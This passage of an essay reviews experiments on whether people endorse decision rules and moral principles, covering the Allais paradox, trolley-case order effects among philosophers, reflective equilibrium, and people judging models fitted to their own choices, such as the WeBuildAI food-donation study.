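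Accepting such a rule is a kind of endorsement, because the rule concerns how people want to choose. Showing them the choices it would have changed then tests whether they still want it.

### Allais's problem in a hundred tickets

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put a problem like this one to the American statistician Leonard Savage. The first choice is between $1 million for certain (A) and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million (C) and a 10% chance of $5 million (D). Many people choose A and D, as Savage did. Now suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each gamble:

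| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

With the last column covered, C is identical to A and D to B. Weber's *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes the second pair as the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both gambles. The sure-thing principle is to ignore any outcome that two options share, so it allows choosing A and C, or B and D, but not A and D.

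No set of values for the prizes can produce both A and D. If u is what a prize is worth to someone, and winning nothing is worth zero, then choosing A means that u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.89 × u($1 million), so 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Choosing D means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is less than 0.10 × u($5 million).

Savage changed his second choice to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought choosing A and D was perfectly reasonable. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million. In the second pair, a person will probably win nothing either way, and 10 tickets are almost as good as 11, so they may as well try for the bigger prize.

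### Reading the argument for the other side

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave people problems in which they were likely to break several rules of decision theory, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Participants generally found transitivity convincing and wanted to correct choices that broke it. But because they were talking with an expert on decisions, it is hard to tell whether they were convinced or just being agreeable.

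In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky replaced the conversation with written arguments. They gave 29 people imaginary choices based on Allais's problem and a similar one by Daniel Ellsberg, in which some of the odds are unknown. People who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's case for ignoring shared outcomes, while those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Few changed their answers, and the most common response was still to break the principle.

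*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments that confirmed this result with larger samples and real payments. In one, 60 of 147 people broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterward, but many of them were not the same people. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 began to follow it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 began to break it after reading Allais's. Some of these people might have changed their answers without reading any argument. Still, a system that presented only Savage's argument would have recorded 32 people correcting themselves, but not how easily others switched the other way.

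### Letting a rule choose for real money

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the rules before showing them any particular choice. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six rules about lotteries:

- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A when only A and B are on offer.
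- Dominance: if A gives a better chance than B of beating any given amount, choose A.
- Consistency: if you choose A over B once, always do so.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, mixing the same third lottery into both doesn't change that.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, swapping it for another shared part doesn't change which you prefer.

Branch independence is the rule at stake in Allais's problem, where tickets 12 to 100 change from $1 million to nothing for both gambles.

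Colored circles stood for the lotteries, so people knew only that the prizes would lie between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them. Suppose transitivity was selected for payment and a person had chosen A over B and B over C. If they had accepted the rule, they would automatically play A instead of C. Otherwise, they would choose between A and C themselves. Letting a rule make a paid decision takes more commitment than tapping yes, but it also appeals to people who dislike deciding.

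Nielsen and Rehbeck added a reversed version of each rule to measure that appeal and any wish to please the experimenters. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C instead of A. Anyone who accepts whatever is on the screen would accept these control rules too.

Between 82% and 90% of people accepted each real rule, with an average of about 85%. Between 5% and 15% accepted each control rule, with an average of about 11%. So most people were responding to the content of the rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in their appendix that 39% accepted all six real rules and none of the controls.

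People were no more likely to follow rules they had accepted than rules they had declined. They broke accepted rules 30% of the time and declined rules 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experimenters had picked lotteries known to cause violations, so these rates are weak evidence of how often people break such rules in everyday choices.

### How people resolved the conflicts

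Each time someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the screen showed the rule and those choices, and explained which choices would have followed the rule. Leaving everything unchanged took no effort.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
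| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six real rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices but either still broke the rule or also dropped it. The 47% depends heavily on the dominance rule, which produced two-fifths of the conflicts. If each rule counted equally, the figure would be about 57%.

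The control rules give a rough measure of how often people give in to whatever rule they are shown. People changed their choices to fit a reversed rule in 20% of conflicts, though it is hard to see why anyone would sincerely want to obey one. This figure comes from the minority who had accepted a control rule, and they might be unusually compliant or confused. But Nielsen and Rehbeck found a similar gap among people who had accepted both a rule and its reverse. These people changed their choices to fit the real rule in 40% of conflicts and the reversed one in 19%.

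Someone who leaves a conflict alone may have a considered position, like the student who defended both his choice and his prices, or may just be tired. People left 31% of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 40% at their last, although that rise could be due to chance. In a separate version of the experiment, people paid $1 to make a choice themselves, accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%, which is too large a rise to dismiss as chance.

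Some people may also not have understood the explanation. Dominance was the most popular rule, yet people left almost half of the conflicts between it and their choices unresolved.

### The same test with other samples

Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence alone with 500 people online. This time, 75% accepted the rule and 25% accepted its reverse. When people's choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whichever of the two rules it was. For independence, then, these changes are not evidence of anything beyond compliance.

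People who did worse on a set of trick questions were more likely to keep the rule and change their choices. The lower-scoring group changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped independence in 17%, while the higher-scoring group did each about equally often. People who dropped the rule took longer to make their first click (41 seconds, compared with 28 for those who changed their choices). The quick changes could reflect a strong preference for the rule, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, but people who simply went along with the rule would also be quick.

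Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data rule by rule, accounting for repeated answers from the same people. People clearly changed their choices more often to fit the real rule than its reverse for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The other four rules may still appeal to people. Reversed consistency, for instance, produced only seven conflicts, too few for a useful comparison.

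They also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the pattern but with much lower numbers. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the real rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. Online, 78% accepted the real rule and 51% accepted the reverse, which would take away their favorite lottery as soon as a third option disappeared. People therefore accepted the real rule only one and a half times as often as its reverse, compared with about seven times as often in the laboratory, so accepting a rule online was much weaker evidence that someone had understood it and wanted it.

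### Reconsidering retirement investments

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement, without ever asking them to accept a rule. They presented the same decision in several ways. For example, a gamble might appear both as a single lottery and as a lottery whose prize is another lottery. When a student's answers differed, the survey pointed this out and let them reconsider.

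This method puts some pressure on people to be consistent but lets them choose which answer to change. Someone who was cautious under one description and bold under the other could settle on either. If most people change their answers in the same direction, that is better evidence of what they want than agreement with a rule the experimenter has just explained. But people never say whether they want the underlying rule to govern their other choices.

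On average, the students' reconsidered choices fit almost all the rules better. The exception involved a counterfactual reference point, meaning an outcome that might have happened but didn't. If students had simply been revising whatever was flagged as inconsistent in the survey, they should have revised these choices too. They may have thought, as Allais did, that it was legitimate to care about what might have happened.

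In a summary of the project under the same title, Benjamin (2022) calls the updated choices "reasoned" and states the key assumption that they are closer to people's true preferences. The assumption matters because an adviser would act on the result. Kimball (2020) points out in the blog post *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball* that advisers usually measure whether a client is more or less cautious than other people, while economic theory requires a number for risk aversion.

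In a standard formula for dividing savings between stocks and a safe asset, the share in stocks is inversely proportional to the client's risk aversion. Suppose reconsidering their answers halved every client's risk aversion, from 6 to 3 or from 4 to 2. Their ranking would stay the same, but the formula would double the share each of them should hold in stocks. An adviser would then have to decide whether the first or second answers represent the client.

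### Good reasons to break a rule

Herweg and colleagues quote an objection by Benjamin and colleagues to the experiment with control rules. An abstract rule looks simple and correct, and participants see no reason on the screen why anyone might reject it. Putting it among absurd reversed rules may make it look even better.

Regret is one possible reason to reject even transitivity. In this example from Herweg and colleagues, a random draw decides which column pays out:

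| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose option Y over option X, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They may then choose Z over Y, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These preferences are circular, but each follows from the same wish to avoid missing out. In an earlier experiment that used half these amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 people made this cycle of choices.

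Herweg and colleagues ran a new version with 237 people in Bonn. They removed the control rules, made the possible regrets visible and called each rule a "choice assistant". Acceptance averaged 61% across four rules, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence, which 82% had accepted in Ohio. Much of the Ohio support for branch independence seems to have depended on how the experimenters presented it, although the two studies also worded and illustrated the rule differently.

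Everyone could revise their choices, including people who had declined a rule or never broken it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, 70% were intentional.

That figure contradicts Nielsen and Rehbeck less sharply than it seems to. People who declined a rule at the start, broke it and changed nothing count as intentional violators, even though they never had a conflict to resolve. Among people who had accepted the rule at first, the intentional share was 13% for dominance, a little under half for transitivity and consistency, and 63% for branch independence. These numbers are more relevant to a system that confronts users with principles they have already accepted, and they suggest that the answer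 depends on the principle.

Whether people violated dominance depended on how the lotteries were displayed. About half violated it when the layout showed or described which outcomes would occur together. None of the 112 others who saw each lottery as a plain list of prizes and chances did. The plain list made the better lottery easy to spot, but it also hid the possible regrets, so the difference alone can't show whether the violations were errors.

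### Mistake, pressure or a new preference

People who revise a choice could be correcting a slip that had nothing to do with the rule. Suppose someone prefers lottery P to lottery Q but picks Q by accident one time in five. Faced with the same choice twice, they will give matching answers 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and break the consistency rule the other 32%. If everyone who broke the rule answered both questions again, 68% of them would now obey it, even if they never considered the rule.

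Testing control rules doesn't expose this problem. People whose answers matched the real rule have broken the reversed rule, and if they answered afresh, only 32% would come to fit the reversed one. The real rule would therefore seem to beat its reverse by 36 percentage points, even though nobody had considered either. It helps to let people who obeyed the rule revise their choices too, because if the changes are random, many of these people should start breaking it.

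The experiment in Bonn allows this check. Its published percentages imply that in about 568 cases people had obeyed a rule before revising, and in only about 7 of these did they break it afterward. In roughly 380 cases they had broken a rule, and in about 73 of these they ended up both accepting and obeying it. So people moved toward the rules, and random answering can't explain the shift. But they saw their old answers before deciding whether to change them, which would have discouraged random changes, and pressure could also have moved them toward the rules.

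If people revise their choices because they feel pressured to follow a rule, they should be equally willing to fit the reverse of that rule, as happened with independence online. The effect should also fade once the rule is off the screen. Someone who had corrected a mistake should make the revised choice again a week later and apply the rule to new lotteries without a reminder. The experiments in Ohio and Bonn can't test either prediction, because each took place in a single session.

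A new preference could also pass those tests. A person persuaded by Allais's argument might go on choosing A and D for years, and a person persuaded by Savage's might go on choosing A and C. Repeated measurement can show that a preference has lasted, but not that the person held it before the experiment.

One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and ended up switching them all to what the rule would pick. This person may have had no clear preference between those lotteries and used the rule to decide. In that case, an app that recorded the first choices as errors would be wrong about them, even if it were right to follow the rule from then on.

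## Revising moral principles and judgments about cases

When choices conflicted with a rule in those experiments, people could give up either one. Many moral philosophers think people should work out their principles in the same way, adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. A user who had reached this state would seem to offer a system the best endorsement it could get. How good that endorsement is depends on what the user changed to get there, and on whether a different starting point would have led to a different result.

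### Fitting principles to judgments

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s, in a discussion of logic. He argued that rules of inference are justified by fitting the inferences people accept, and that inferences are justified by fitting accepted rules. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless, because people can amend a rule that leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference that breaks a rule they won't amend.

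John Rawls gave the method its name and made it famous in ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he started only from considered judgments, which people make without hesitation when they are well informed, aren't scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

Someone who finds principles that fit these judgments, and changes only a few outlying judgments, has reached a narrow equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares such principles to a grammar, which describes how a person already speaks. Agreeing with them is therefore close to recognizing how one already judges. Agreeing with principles in a wide equilibrium is closer to endorsing them, because the person has also considered rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may have abandoned judgments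 that once seemed certain.

In 1979, Norman Daniels described wide reflective equilibrium as agreement among considered judgments, principles and background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. He required the background theories to have some support of their own. If someone defends high taxes on the rich with the theory that nobody deserves their income, but believes the theory only because high taxes seem fair, the theory gives no extra support to the original judgment.

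### Killing one patient to save five

Suppose someone believes that people should always do whatever saves the most lives. They hear about a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one person and transplanting the organs. Like nearly everyone, they think the surgeon must not do it. They also think it would be fine to divert a runaway train from five people onto a side track, where it would kill one.

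They could restore agreement in several ways:

| Revision | Killing for the organs | Diverting the train |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the principle and change the judgment about the surgeon | Right | Right |
| Replace the principle with "never kill, even to save more lives" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Add an exception against using someone's death as a means | Wrong | Permissible |

The exception in the last row comes from the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm someone uses as a means to an end as worse than harm they only foresee. The surgeon can't save anyone without the dead person's organs, but the train would still miss the five if the person on the side track jumped clear.

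Someone can also deny that the principle and the judgment conflict. If surgeons killed people for their organs, patients would avoid hospitals and more of them might die. But someone who would still object to a killing that nobody ever found out about has a different reason for the judgment, so the conflict remains.

A background theory might count against the judgment itself. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people recoil from pushing someone in front of a train because human emotions evolved when violence was face to face, and that the reaction is therefore a poor moral guide. Someone who agreed might come to distrust their reaction to the surgeon too.

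### What one counterexample changes

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether the transplant case weakens people's support for the principle. They had 195 people judge six short stories online. The last story was the transplant case for one group and had nothing to do with morality for the other. Everyone then used a slider to rate how much they agreed that you should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The researchers mixed in five other statements to hide their aim. About six hours later, 67 people came back and rated the principle again.

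Among these 67 people, those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 six hours later.

A second experiment, with 117 people in the final analysis, added groups who rated the principle only when they came back. If readers of the case had lowered their ratings just to match the answer they had given a moment earlier, reading the case should have made no difference in these groups. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who hadn't read the case would rate the principle higher than a randomly chosen person who had, so 50% means no effect. The figures for the first experiment were converted by assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

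| When people rated the principle | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the stories | 71% | 82% |
| Again about six hours later | 66% | 80% |
| Only about six hours later | not tested | 67% |

People therefore seem to revise the principle without anyone asking them about it. The 67% comes from just 53 people, though, and is lower than the 80% for people who had also rated the principle earlier. Stating a new view may make people more likely to keep it, but the groups were too small to tell.

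No participant rated the principle before reading the stories, so the experiments compare groups rather than track whether individuals changed their minds. The researchers also never asked participants to reconsider their judgment of the surgeon. So a lower rating of the principle could come from someone who now rejects all killing, someone who now accepts the doctrine of double effect, or someone who is just less sure.

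Some people may have changed how they read the sentence instead of what they valued. Before reading about a surgeon killing for organs, they might have taken "whatever means necessary" to mean something like breaking a speed limit. Horne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a note, though they find it plausible that people had killing in mind all along. Whether people changed their reading or their values, a system that recorded their agreement before they had thought of such a case would have overestimated their support for the principle.

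### Seeing two dilemmas together

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman and Bazerman, 2017) examines judgments about cases instead. In one dilemma, a switch would divert a runaway boxcar away from three workers and kill one person on a side track. In the other, a switch would open a trapdoor and drop a large man in front of a boxcar, killing him but saving five workers. The researchers showed 300 people online either one dilemma or both. Those who saw both had time to flip only one switch.

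| What people saw | Divert the boxcar | Drop the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the diverting dilemma | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Only the dropping dilemma | – | 41% | 59% |
| Both | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

Support for diverting fell by 57 percentage points, but much of that fall didn't require anyone to change their mind. Dropping the man saves five people and diverting saves three, so anyone willing to do either has a reason to drop him when both are possible. If everyone willing to drop the man was also willing to divert the boxcar, 34.5% of people were willing only to divert it. They should still have chosen to divert it when they saw both dilemmas, but only 18.1% of people did.

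The second experiment, with 510 people after exclusions, showed the same pattern. When people were asked what they *would* do, 23% chose diverting, compared with the 46% the calculation predicts. When they were asked what they *should* do, 19% chose it, compared with a predicted 35%. So about half the people who might have distinguished between the two killings seem to have stopped doing so when they saw the dilemmas together.

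Some participants apparently decided to do nothing. But when the researchers took that option away from the 62 people who had chosen it in the second experiment, 37 chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. Their refusal to act may have been a way to avoid a hard decision, or they may have thought that if they had to kill someone, they should at least save the most people.

A third experiment asked 330 people how moral the actions were. When people rated one action alone, diverting scored 6.0 on a ten-point scale and dropping scored 5.0, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. When people compared the two directly, they slightly favored dropping (0.21 standard deviations from neutral). Here too, only people who saw both actions could tell that dropping saved two more lives.

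People moved toward opposite principles. Some wanted to save the most lives, and others refused to kill anyone. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe this as greater moral consistency, but diverting the boxcar while refusing to drop the man is also consistent, under the doctrine of double effect. The researchers think people abandon that principle partly because it is hard to put into words, since most participants in earlier research couldn't state it when they tried to justify their judgments. If so, showing people dilemmas side by side favors principles that are easy to state, which aren't necessarily the ones people care about most.

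### The order of the cases

If reflection corrects for where people happen to start, people who consider the same cases in a different order should reach the same conclusions, and philosophers should be especially likely to do so. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested philosophers, other academics, and people outside universities. In one pair of cases, the first involved saving five people by pushing a man in front of a boxcar, and the second involved saving them by flipping a switch to divert it onto one person.

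Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 54% rated the two actions equally good or bad, compared with 73% of those who read the pushing case first. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that among ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 50% with the switch case first and 75% with the pushing case first. The effects in the other groups were about as large. So at least 19% of the philosophers would have compared the cases differently in the other order, although most may have been unaffected.

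People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn flipping the switch as well, but people who had just approved of flipping the switch still condemned pushing. When the two judgments conflicted, people mostly changed the weaker one.

At the end, participants said whether using a death as a means to save people is better than, worse than or the same as causing one as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed double effect, the view that using a death as a means is worse, compared with 46% of those who had read the pushing case first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to encourage or discourage such distinctions, the figures were 70% and 28% for philosophers, and 62% and 29% for ethicists with doctorates. All the philosophers had read the same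 cases by then, so extra information can't explain the differences.

A philosopher who judges the two cases differently and endorses the doctrine of double effect has a coherent view, and so does one who condemns both actions and rejects the doctrine. Neither would find a conflict between their principles and their judgments, even if they disagreed only because they had read the two cases in a different order.

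Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, objected that looking for a principle that fits one's judgments is the proper method of ethics, not a fallacy. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem was that the order of the cases had influenced the judgments, and the philosophers would not accept that order as a reason for endorsing a principle.

### Does more reflection help?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) ran a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Participants given these instructions took about twice as long as the others.

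The extra reflection changed their answers, with only 39% rating the two cases equally, compared with 54% of those without the instructions. But the reflection did not reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who said their opinions had been stable before the study. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the cases equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second.

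This time, order did not affect which principle philosophers endorsed. Among those who read the switch case first, 59% endorsed double effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The margin of error rules out a difference as large as the earlier 16 points under the new conditions. But the conditions had changed quite a lot. A trapdoor replaced the push for half the participants, and some unrelated problems came before the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few for a useful comparison.

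The choice of cases may have affected another principle. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said it was better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. So there is good evidence that irrelevant details of presentation affect philosophers' judgments about cases, but the evidence that they affect philosophers' principles is mixed.

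### Different starting points, different conclusions

Even a small effect on one judgment could lead someone to a different principle. Suppose we score how reluctant a philosopher is to give up a conviction or adopt a complicated principle. Giving up the judgment that pushing is wrong scores 9 points, and accepting double effect scores 4. Giving up the judgment that diverting is fine scores 5 if the philosopher reads the switch case first, but only 3 if the pushing case comes first. If the philosopher makes the change with the lowest score, they will accept double effect after reading the switch case first, but give up the judgment about diverting after reading the pushing case first.

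| Principle | What accepting it requires | Cost, switch first | Cost, push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Approving of pushing | 9 | 9 |
| Never kill | Condemning the switch | 5 | 3 |
| Double effect | A more complicated principle | 4 | 4 |

If the philosopher considers the switch case first, the solution that requires the least revision is the doctrine of double effect, but if the pushing case comes first, it is a rule never to kill. The order of the cases decides the result even though the philosopher makes the best available revision each time.

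In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) developed a full formal model of the method, which almost nobody had attempted before. The model weighs how well a theory accounts for a person's commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the final commitments are to the original ones. Researchers can run a model like this from many starting points and see how often the results agree.

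Rawls accepted that even one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the course of reflection might determine which they reached. The philosopher Richard Brandt made the more basic objection that believing something firmly doesn't make it credible, so a set of firm beliefs could fit together perfectly and still be fiction. For example, someone convinced that morality requires random killing might build a coherent system around that conviction.

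Filtering the starting judgments as Rawls proposed would probably not have prevented the order effects, because the philosophers in the reflection group were well informed, had time to think and had no obvious stake in the answers. Excluding hesitant judgments can even make things worse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with far-right commitments also feels a vague sympathy for equality. The filter would keep the commitments and remove the sympathy that might have led the person to question them.

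A stricter filter could exclude unjustified beliefs from the start, but someone would then have to decide which beliefs were unjustified before the reflection that was supposed to settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar difficulty with inferring values from behavior, which requires the observer to supply normative assumptions.

Daniels's background theories offer another remedy, since someone who learns about order effects can try to correct for them, though this may not work. When a reader suggested telling philosophers about the effects and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel thought it might help but might also make the effects larger by strengthening their wish to be consistent. Critics also object that the method gives no guidance of its own, because it absorbs every criticism as one more background theory. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this, but replies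 that the method still rules out protecting a favored class of judgments from revision in advance.

When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon suggests retracing their steps to find where they diverged and asking which of them made the better decision there. If neither made a mistake, both views may be equally justified. Even then, a system that has to act for one person would need to pick a view.

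Testing whether a conclusion is stable may be more practical. The transplant experiments used a six-hour delay to test whether revisions last. But a revision can last for years and still depend on which case came first, so researchers also need to vary the order. One person would remember the cases the second time, so it's easier to give different people different orders. If a principle gets about the same support in every order, the order probably isn't why people endorse it.

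### A first yes and a later one

People who still endorse a principle after considering a hard case at least know something about what it would require of them. The revisions people make also show which of their convictions are strongest. For example, philosophers changed their minds more readily about flipping the switch in the trolley problem than about pushing someone in front of the trolley.

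The same applies to less dramatic values. Say Ruth moves her slider to $100 a month for every ten minutes of commuting. An hour is then worth $600 a month, so the app shows her a flat that costs $550 a month more than her current choice and is an hour closer to work. She could accept the flat, lower the figure or add a limit on rent. If she keeps the $100 figure after seeing what it implies, that is better evidence that she wants to be guided by it than her first setting was.

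Her answer could still depend on which example the app showed first. If it had started with a flat two hours away by bus, she might have defended the $100 and then accepted the expensive flat to be consistent.

The philosopher Michael DePaul argues that reflective equilibrium should allow for something like a conversion, in which a person rejects most of their initial moral beliefs. A user who changed that much might sincerely endorse a profile that matched few of their past choices. The system should then follow the new profile, but the change wouldn't show that it had inferred the old one badly.

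## Judging a model trained on one's own decisions

Most people in the experiments so far judged a single choice, a tally of answers or a principle. A fitted model is harder to judge, because it contains a weight for every factor and makes predictions about cases the person has never seen. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) let people examine two such models of themselves and pick one to vote on their behalf.

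### Two models of each person

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as shops and canteens to groups such as shelters and food pantries. Sending food to the nearest group shortens the volunteer's drive, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest group may not be the neediest. The charity's dispatchers, who each had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, often chose recipients by convenience. As a result, 20% of the groups received 70% of the donations.

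The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, and Lee and colleagues wanted the people affected by the algorithm to design it. They recruited 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and workers at recipient groups. In the first session, each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary groups should get a donation. The groups differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how recently and how often they had received donations. Software then fitted a weight for each factor, using a formula very similar to the one for Ruth's flats. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted people's answers best.

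In the second session, people wrote a scoring rule by hand. They gave points to each factor, tried the rule on three to five new comparisons and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the software could refit their weights. Lee and colleagues hoped that moving between cases and rules would bring people closer to reflective equilibrium.

Before the third session, the 15 remaining participants answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed each participant graphs of the learned model and the handwritten rule, labeled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and presented both as the participant's own work. They went through every case where the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. Participants then chose the model that best represented their thinking before learning which was which.

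### What people chose and why

Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their handwritten rule. Among the 14 people with complete data, the learned model correctly predicted an average of 83% of the fresh answers, compared with 78% for the handwritten rule. It did better for ten people and worse for three, with one tie.

The ten-to-five split is weaker evidence for learned models than it looks. Many people had built their learned model last, so they may have been choosing their current views over their older ones, regardless of method. They had also seen how each model predicted their answers, so their approval wasn't independent of the model's accuracy. Nobody could reject both models or saw a stranger's model, which could have looked quite familiar because every stakeholder group's average model had distance among its top three factors and favored groups in greater need.

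Some people who chose the learned model liked its finer balance between the factors. Others preferred its linear scoring to their own rules, under which a group's points might drop suddenly once the drive passed a certain length.

Four of the five who kept their own rule said it was better at including what mattered to them and leaving out what didn't. Their learned models contained patterns they disagreed with. For example, a model might give steadily more points to larger organizations. The model could have inferred such a pattern wrongly from a few dozen noisy answers, or the person could really have a habit they disapprove of. The person's objection alone isn't enough to determine which is true.

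One volunteer had sometimes favored small organizations and sometimes large ones. While writing the rule, this person decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the next round of comparisons to check whether they could ignore it. So the final learned model reflected choices the volunteer had already tried to correct.

### One question, two interpretations

The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule over the learned model, although the model had matched 45 of his 50 new answers and the rule only 38. He didn't trust his answers to the comparisons, and he thought a policy should come from principles rather than from decisions about individual cases.

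A member of the charity's staff chose the learned model over the rule she had written. The comparisons had reminded her of her daily work, so she had focused on practical matters such as travel time. Her rule had favored groups in poorer areas. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond her usual thinking, but decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

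The director and the staff member were both asked which model best represented them. The director seems to have taken this to mean which model he endorsed. The staff member may have been describing how she worked, or she may have concluded on reflection that practical limits should come first.

Her two models conflict much as people's preferences do when they choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. She thought of one set of considerations when comparing and another when scoring. Testing the models on 50 more comparisons can't show which is right, because the learned model was trained on the same kind of question.

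Afterward, the charity's algorithm combined all 23 people's models, counting each model's ranking of the possible recipients as that person's vote. Eight of those people had never compared their model with an alternative.

### Asking the same moral question again

A person's approval of a model is also harder to interpret if they would have made different choices on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how often people change their choices about who should receive a kidney. People saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the pairs harder to recognize.

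People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86% to 88% of the time on three divisive pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Someone who gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time would contradict themselves about a quarter of the time if asked it twice.

After each choice in the larger study, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let the participant go back. People changed their answers in fewer than 2% of trials, even for the divisive pairs, so they confirmed most of the choices that went against their usual answers.

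Haste doesn't seem to explain the unusual answers, which took longer than the usual ones (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1). People were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Someone who is indifferent between two patients could switch answers without any change in values. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close calls, where answers are least reliable, are also the most informative cases for estimating someone's weights.

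To see whether the weights themselves changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. These are the average results for one type of model in the larger study:

| Models compared | Share of pairs with the same prediction |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 73% |
| The same person in two sessions | 80% |
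| A simulated person who always follows one rule, in two sessions | 89% |

Models of the same person agreed only slightly more often than models of different people, but this gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Each same-person model used only one session, so it contained more estimation error than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. Estimation error alone made the simulated person's models disagree 11% of the time.

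Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the gap could also arise because people wavered on close calls, while the simulated person never did.

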